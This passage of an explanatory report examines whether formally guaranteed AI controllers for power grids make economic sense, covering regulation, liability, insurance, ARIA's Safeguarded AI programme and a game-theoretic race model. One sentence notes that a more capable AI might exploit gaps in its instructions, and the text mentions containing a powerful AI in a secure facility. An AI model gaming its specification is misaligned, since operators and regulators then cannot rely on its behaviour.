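Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector*, published in May 2025, is also guidance. It advises energy companies to match their precautions to the risk, and leaves them responsible under their existing licences and the general law. It doesn't set a maximum failure rate for AI or create a licence for autonomous controllers.

Some other British industries have stricter rules. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Parliament required offshore operators to submit a safety case, and today they may not operate without one that the regulator has accepted. Companies that run gas networks also need an accepted safety case. Electricity has no equivalent requirement, even though a national blackout could do more damage than most gas accidents.

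A safety case suits a quantitative guarantee because the operator has to state each claim and support it. For the battery fleet, the case might begin by claiming that the controller causes at most one blackout in 10,000 years. The proof would support that claim within the world model. Site tests would support the assumption about the relays, and drills would support the claim that the backup takes over in time. An inspector could accept the proof and still reject the case because nobody had tested enough relays.

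People who write a safety case can also persuade themselves too easily, because they set out to show that the system is safe and may stop looking for reasons why it isn't. A precise number near the top of the argument could make this worse, so an independent team should probably write the argument that the system is unsafe.

### Aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators already require very small failure probabilities for some functions, but they have been slow to allow machine learning in those functions. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper that included an objective for developers to provide quantifiable bounds on generalisation. Such a bound limits how much worse a neural network may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. Like an evaluation score, it covers only average performance over situations similar to those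 in the data.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in a consultation draft. The draft covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous AI for later. It does not provide a way to certify an aircraft that a neural network flies alone. The AI Act does not provide one either, because it leaves most requirements for aviation to the sector's own law.

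European nuclear regulators are more sceptical of very low failure rates. In their common position on safety-critical software, they advise extreme caution about any claim that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Even with a proof that the battery fleet's backup fails only once in a million uses, the operator might therefore get credit for only one failure in 10,000. To claim a lower rate, the operator would have to add a second, different backup.

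Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also expects the developer of complex safety software to show that it followed good practice at every stage, and an independent team to examine and test the finished product. A formal proof can be part of either, but doesn't remove the need for the other.

Federal rules allow only licensed operators to manipulate the controls of existing American reactors. Automatic shutdown systems are normal, but an AI that ran the reactor by itself would be hard to fit within those rules. In 2024, the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint considerations on AI, which recommend considering the AI's degree of autonomy together with the consequences of its failure. These recommendations are not binding, and they don't set a numerical safety threshold at which full autonomy would be acceptable.

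### What the engineering standards allow

IEC 61508, which supplies the SIL targets, predates modern machine learning. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults in software for SIL 2 and above. It doesn't discuss neural networks that control equipment, but many engineers treat that advice as a warning against AI in safety functions generally.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies, is more permissive. It sorts AI technology into three classes: AI that can meet existing safety standards as it is, AI that can meet them with additional measures, and AI for which no adequate assurance method is known. The report also considers what the AI does, since an AI that could interfere with a safety function needs stronger assurance than one that cannot. The battery controller would probably need additional measures, namely the monitor and the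 backup. A technical report provides information and sets no requirements, so following it does not earn a SIL.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Place for a probability bound |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with infrastructure duties from 2 December 2027 | The supplier chooses thresholds for its tests |
| EU classification guidelines | Draft, and advisory even when final | None, though a backup can affect the classification |
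| NERC standards | Binding in the US | None for an AI controller |
| CISA's principles | Guidance | None |
| Ofgem's AI guidance | Guidance | None required |
| British gas and offshore safety cases | Binding | Can support the operator's argument |
| EASA's AI specifications | Proposed in November 2025 | Aviation's existing targets still apply |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report | Helps engineers decide whether AI can support a SIL claim |

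### Who pays when a certified controller fails?

A certificate would not give the operator immunity. In Britain, an employer commits a crime if it fails to protect the public as far as is reasonably practicable, and once prosecutors show that people were at risk, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A certificate would help with that proof, but it could also help the prosecution, because it lists the assumptions that the company knew it was relying on. If the list included "no more than 30 batteries disconnect together" and nobody had checked the relays, prosecutors could argue that the company should have checked them.

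The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules, the court presumes it was defective, though meeting them doesn't create a presumption that it wasn't.

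In many countries the manufacturer can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A thorough search of the world model might help to establish that, but it would be a poor defence in the case of the relays, because a test at a few sites would have revealed them. The manufacturer of a defective component can also be liable, so the supplier of the battery controller could not necessarily pass the whole claim to the firm that installed it. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

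Most losses from a blackout fall outside these rules. The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not a factory's lost production. American courts have also protected electricity companies. During New York's 1977 blackout, a tenant fell on an unlit staircase. The electricity company had been found grossly negligent in another case, but the state's highest court ruled in 1985 that the tenant could not sue it because his landlord held the contract for the staircase's lighting.

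Limits on an operator's liability also limit what a certificate could save it on insurance. Suppose a blackout costs the country £5 billion, but the operator is legally liable for only £200 million. If the insurer accepts the certified limit of one such blackout in 10,000 years, the expected claim is £20,000 a year. If it thinks there is a 1% chance each year that an error in the world model will cause one, the expected claim is about £2 million. Even a certificate that removed all of the insurer's doubts would save the operator only about £2 million a year in expected claims, a tenth of the £20 million assumed earlier for modelling, proof and monitoring.

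Lawmakers could increase the reward by making the operator pay for more of the damage. Nuclear law already generally makes a plant's operator liable without proof of fault, up to a limit, and requires it to carry insurance. If the battery operator had to cover the full £5 billion, the same doubt about the world model would cost it £50 million a year. An insurer would then have good reason to send its own engineers to check the relays.

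## Would operators choose guaranteed AI over mainstream AI?

Operators currently have little outside incentive to buy a guarantee, because grid regulators don't require one and the saving on insurance is small. ARIA planned to get a guaranteed product into service to find out whether operators would want a guarantee anyway, but it cancelled that part of the programme before anyone had built the product.

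### What became of the test

ARIA's 2024 call for the second phase of its applications work lists a budget of £8.4 million in the summary and £8.2 million in the main text. ARIA invited operators to apply alongside product developers so that future customers would help define the product. The stretch goal was for one of those customers to be using the product by 2028.

ARIA's June 2025 plan was to choose two to four fields by July 2026, finish the modelling and proof software around September 2027, and have deployable products or real pilots by the end of that year. The teams would have had prototypes earlier, but only three or four months with the finished tools. Even if everything had gone to plan, the result might have been a trial too short to show much about long-term value.

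The same 2025 call offered £18 million to a single British non-profit to train AI to write world models, proofs and controllers. ARIA stopped the selection and moved the money to the software tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple said every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the non-profit was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway. He already considered it more likely than not that he would choose no team, and he agreed when ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

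By May 2026, ARIA had also cancelled the second applications phase, because openly available models had undercut its plan to keep a powerful AI inside a secure facility and release only the narrow controllers that the AI produced. In her revised thesis, Ammann added a third reason, which was that a timely international consensus on using gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

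| What changed | What ARIA did | What it means for a guaranteed grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI improved faster than expected | Moved £18 million from machine learning to tools | Unclear, because proofs get cheaper but mainstream AI gets better |
| Powerful AI became openly available | Cancelled the second phase for physical systems | Little, because the possible savings and the cost of a blackout stay the same |
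| International consensus became less likely | Turned to resilience | Fewer governments may require guarantees |

None of these reasons confirms or refutes the claim that guaranteed AI adds no economic value. No operator had bought a safeguarded controller, or tried one and rejected it. ARIA's decision to stop may be some evidence that demand was weak, but a public funder that wants to reduce the danger from AI can have good reasons to drop a product that would have sold.

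The test is unlikely to resume soon. In early December 2026, ARIA's programme page described extensions for a few pilot teams as under consideration and named none. The page still lists grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials among the possible demonstrations, but the eight new projects are all in cybersecurity. The programme's last year is 2027, and the first pilots started about six months after ARIA's 2024 call, so even a new call in January 2027 would leave only about half a year for the work.

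### Why cybersecurity came first

In the November interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once linked their sites with dedicated wires, but many of those links now run over the internet, where AI is making sophisticated attacks easier. He preferred software partly because results come faster than in physical systems. He also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the toolkit's problems, since a proof checker is harder to game than a set of tests.

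ARIA first offered £20 million for this work, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, and later awarded slightly more. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under ARIA's continuing call, teams work in eight-week cycles and a separate partner attacks what they build. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5–3.5 million per team and a cut-off of 31 October 2026 for the next proposals. As of early December, ARIA's programme page showed no awards from that round.

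A guarantee is easier to provide for a firewall than for a grid controller, because the specification covers only what the program may do with each message and doesn't require a model of the weather or electric-car owners. Verified software was already known to be possible, so a verified firewall would mainly show that AI has made proofs cheaper or extended them to larger programs. That would help a future grid project, but it would not show that an operator is willing to give up revenue for a guarantee, because a firewall protects the grid in the same way whether people or an AI run the grid.

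### The argument that 5% would be enough

ARIA's interest in economic value was partly strategic. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple argued that rivals in the race to build powerful AI could rationally agree to use it only under guarantees. This would require a route to making unconstrained AI safe in less than 15 years, and guaranteed AI would have to earn more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime.

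ARIA (2024) published the game behind this argument as an appendix to the thesis. Two players each choose safe or mainstream AI. Winning the race with mainstream AI that works as intended is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to both players. The other assumptions are:

- mainstream AI ends in disaster with a probability of 50%, and safe AI with 0.6%;
- each player wins half the time if both make the same choice, but a safe player wins only 5% of the time against a mainstream one;
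- the loser keeps 10% of the winner's value if mainstream AI wins, and at least 99% if safe AI wins, because its developers share the benefits;
- safe AI earns a fraction α₀ of mainstream AI's value for T years, and the full value from then on.

Money that arrives later counts for less, by a factor of γ = 1/1.0533 a year. Over all time, the fraction of mainstream AI's value that safe AI can earn is

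α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

For the outcome that Dalrymple hoped a successful programme would make possible, T is 10 years and α₀ is 16.9%. These values make α about 0.66 and give each player the following expected payoffs.

| Player's choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A player who breaks an agreement to be safe wins the race 95% of the time, but half of those wins end in disaster, so they contribute 0.475 to its expected payoff. The 5% of cases in which the safe rival wins add about 0.03, for a total of 0.51. Keeping the agreement is worth 0.66, so neither player gains by breaking it alone. But if the rival is racing, racing is the better reply. This is a stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation and mutual racing are both stable. A player should choose safe AI only if it is at least 57% confident that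 the rival will too.

More players would make that confidence harder to reach. If one defector is enough to restart the race, every rival has to keep its promise. With five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

With these payoffs, cooperation is stable when

α ≥ 1.01 × (1 − a)

where a is the probability that mainstream AI ends in disaster. At 50%, α must be at least 0.505. If safe AI earns 5% of mainstream value in the meantime, the wait can last about 14 years, slightly less than the thesis allows. If the wait is 13 years or less, the agreement is stable even if safe AI earns *nothing* until the end. Dalrymple thought people currently expected 30 years of research and 3% of the value, and he hoped to change this to 13 years and 6%. In his model, the shorter wait makes all the difference between a race and a stable agreement. Doubling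 the value from 3% to 6% without shortening the wait would achieve nothing.

The result also depends heavily on the 50% chance of disaster. Dalrymple chose this figure as the least confident estimate, based on a mathematical argument rather than evidence about AI. The table shows how much safe AI would have to earn during a ten-year wait under other estimates of that chance.

| Chance that mainstream AI ends in disaster | Share of mainstream value that safe AI must earn |
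|---|---|
| 50% | None |
| 40% | 3% |
| 30% | 28% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | Impossible, even at 100% |

So the 5% threshold is persuasive mainly to people who already think mainstream AI is extremely dangerous. More patient players would need less persuading. With a discount rate of 1% instead of 5.33%, they would accept a ten-year wait at about 17% of the value whenever the chance of disaster is above 9%. The discussion under *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a separate analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes the opposite extreme, where both sides prefer racing to pausing together because catastrophe is very unlikely and each side would gain more by winning than it would lose by losing.

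The assumption about sharing is just as important. In the ten-year case, the loser of a safe race must receive at least 49% of what the winner gets; otherwise, a party gains by breaking the agreement. A treaty would have to make the promise to share believable before anyone knew who would win.

A grid operator faces a different choice, because a blackout costs it money but doesn't wipe out everything it owns, and it gains little from restraint by the operator in the next country. If mainstream AI would save £300 million a year, 5% of that is £15 million, less than the £20 million a year assumed earlier for modelling, proof and monitoring. A guaranteed controller could therefore satisfy the strategic argument and still lose money for every operator that installed it.

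### Why operators might refuse to pay

A guarantee could benefit the country even if the operator has no financial reason to buy it, because an operator usually pays for only part of the damage from a blackout. With the earlier illustrative figures, the guarantee costs £80 million a year including conservatism, so it is worth buying for the country if it reduces the annual chance of a £5 billion blackout by at least 1.6 percentage points. If the operator is liable for only £200 million of that damage, the guarantee is worth buying for the operator only if the reduction is at least 40 points. The mainstream controller would have to cause an extra blackout every two and a half years on average, and no regulator would leave such a controller in service for long.

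Mainstream AI may also improve while the operator waits for a guarantee. Suppose a mainstream controller starts with a 6% annual chance of a blackout and each year's version halves it. After two years the chance is 1.5%, and even a perfect guarantee would no longer prevent enough damage to be worth £80 million. A five-year project would finish too late. The operator could not confirm such low rates from its own records, and a more capable AI might be better at exploiting gaps in its instructions. But a manager who sees fewer mistakes each year may still decide that waiting for better mainstream AI costs less than proving a system safe.

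Interlocks, fixed limits and decision support may be cheaper than a guarantee, and the first operator to buy a guarantee would have extra costs. Ammann points out that a regulator or business partner may have to check a proof without seeing confidential data. Suppose the first operator spends £30 million agreeing a method with its regulator, and nine others can then use that method for free. If all ten shared the cost equally, each would pay £3 million, but every operator has a reason to let another go first. This is a good argument for public funding, and ARIA's second phase could have paid for some of that early work.

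### What could make them pay

Regulators could create demand by giving certified controllers more freedom. For example, a regulator might let an uncertified AI control 100 megawatts of batteries and a certified one 1,500. If savings are proportional to fleet size, and the full 1,500-megawatt fleet saves £300 million a year, the uncertified AI saves £20 million. The certified AI saves £220 million after subtracting the cost of the guarantee and the savings lost to conservatism, so the certificate is worth £200 million a year. This rule would also limit the damage from an uncertified AI. But the regulator would have to accept the world model, because a trial with 100 megawatts wouldn't show how the full fleet behaves.

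Fear of a rare disaster could affect operators' choices even without a new rule. Britain's system operator, NESO, is publicly owned. Its managers don't personally keep the money that better balancing saves, but they would have to explain a national blackout to Parliament. They might value a certificate well beyond its expected financial benefit, but they might also prefer to keep AI out of the control loop. Fear of blame therefore strengthens the case for choosing guaranteed AI over mainstream AI more than it strengthens the case for replacing present practice with either.

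Cheaper and tighter proofs are the most likely source of new demand. If AI cut the cost of the guarantee from £20 million to £5 million a year, and the savings lost to conservatism from 20% to 5%, the total cost would fall from £80 million to £20 million a year. For the country as a whole, the guarantee would be worth buying if it prevented one £5 billion blackout every 250 years. An operator liable for only £200 million would still need it to prevent one every ten years. Even with better proofs, such an operator probably won't choose the guarantee unless the law makes it liable for more of the damage.

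### What operators have said so far

The SAGEflex team at PSAL Oxford made the clearest claim of unmet demand. It said that grid operators lacked the guarantees that the team itself was working on.

HASH's interviews with potential users suggest more demand for decision support that staff can check than for autonomous control. ARIA reports that HASH is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. These partnerships are stronger evidence of interest than the interviews, though they are not yet sales.

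Google's data-centre staff asked for autonomous control and accepted it with fixed limits instead of a safety proof, so operators can want autonomy without wanting a guarantee. Those terms are much easier to accept for a cooling plant than for a national grid.

Surveys of barriers to adoption can overstate the market for guarantees, because firms often have several reasons for holding back. For example, if 60 of 100 operators named safety as a barrier, but 45 of them also lacked usable data or had control equipment too old to connect, a guarantee alone would change the decision of at most 15. Even those 15 might choose an interlock instead of a guarantee if the survey offered one.

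There seems to be no published survey of what grid operators would pay for a guarantee. A useful survey would describe three versions of the same controller (one with a certificate, one with fixed limits and one that only advises) and give the price and expected savings of each. Researchers would also ask both the operators and the regulator whether the regulator would allow each version. Operators would still only be stating what they intend to buy, so asking them for a deposit would be a better test.
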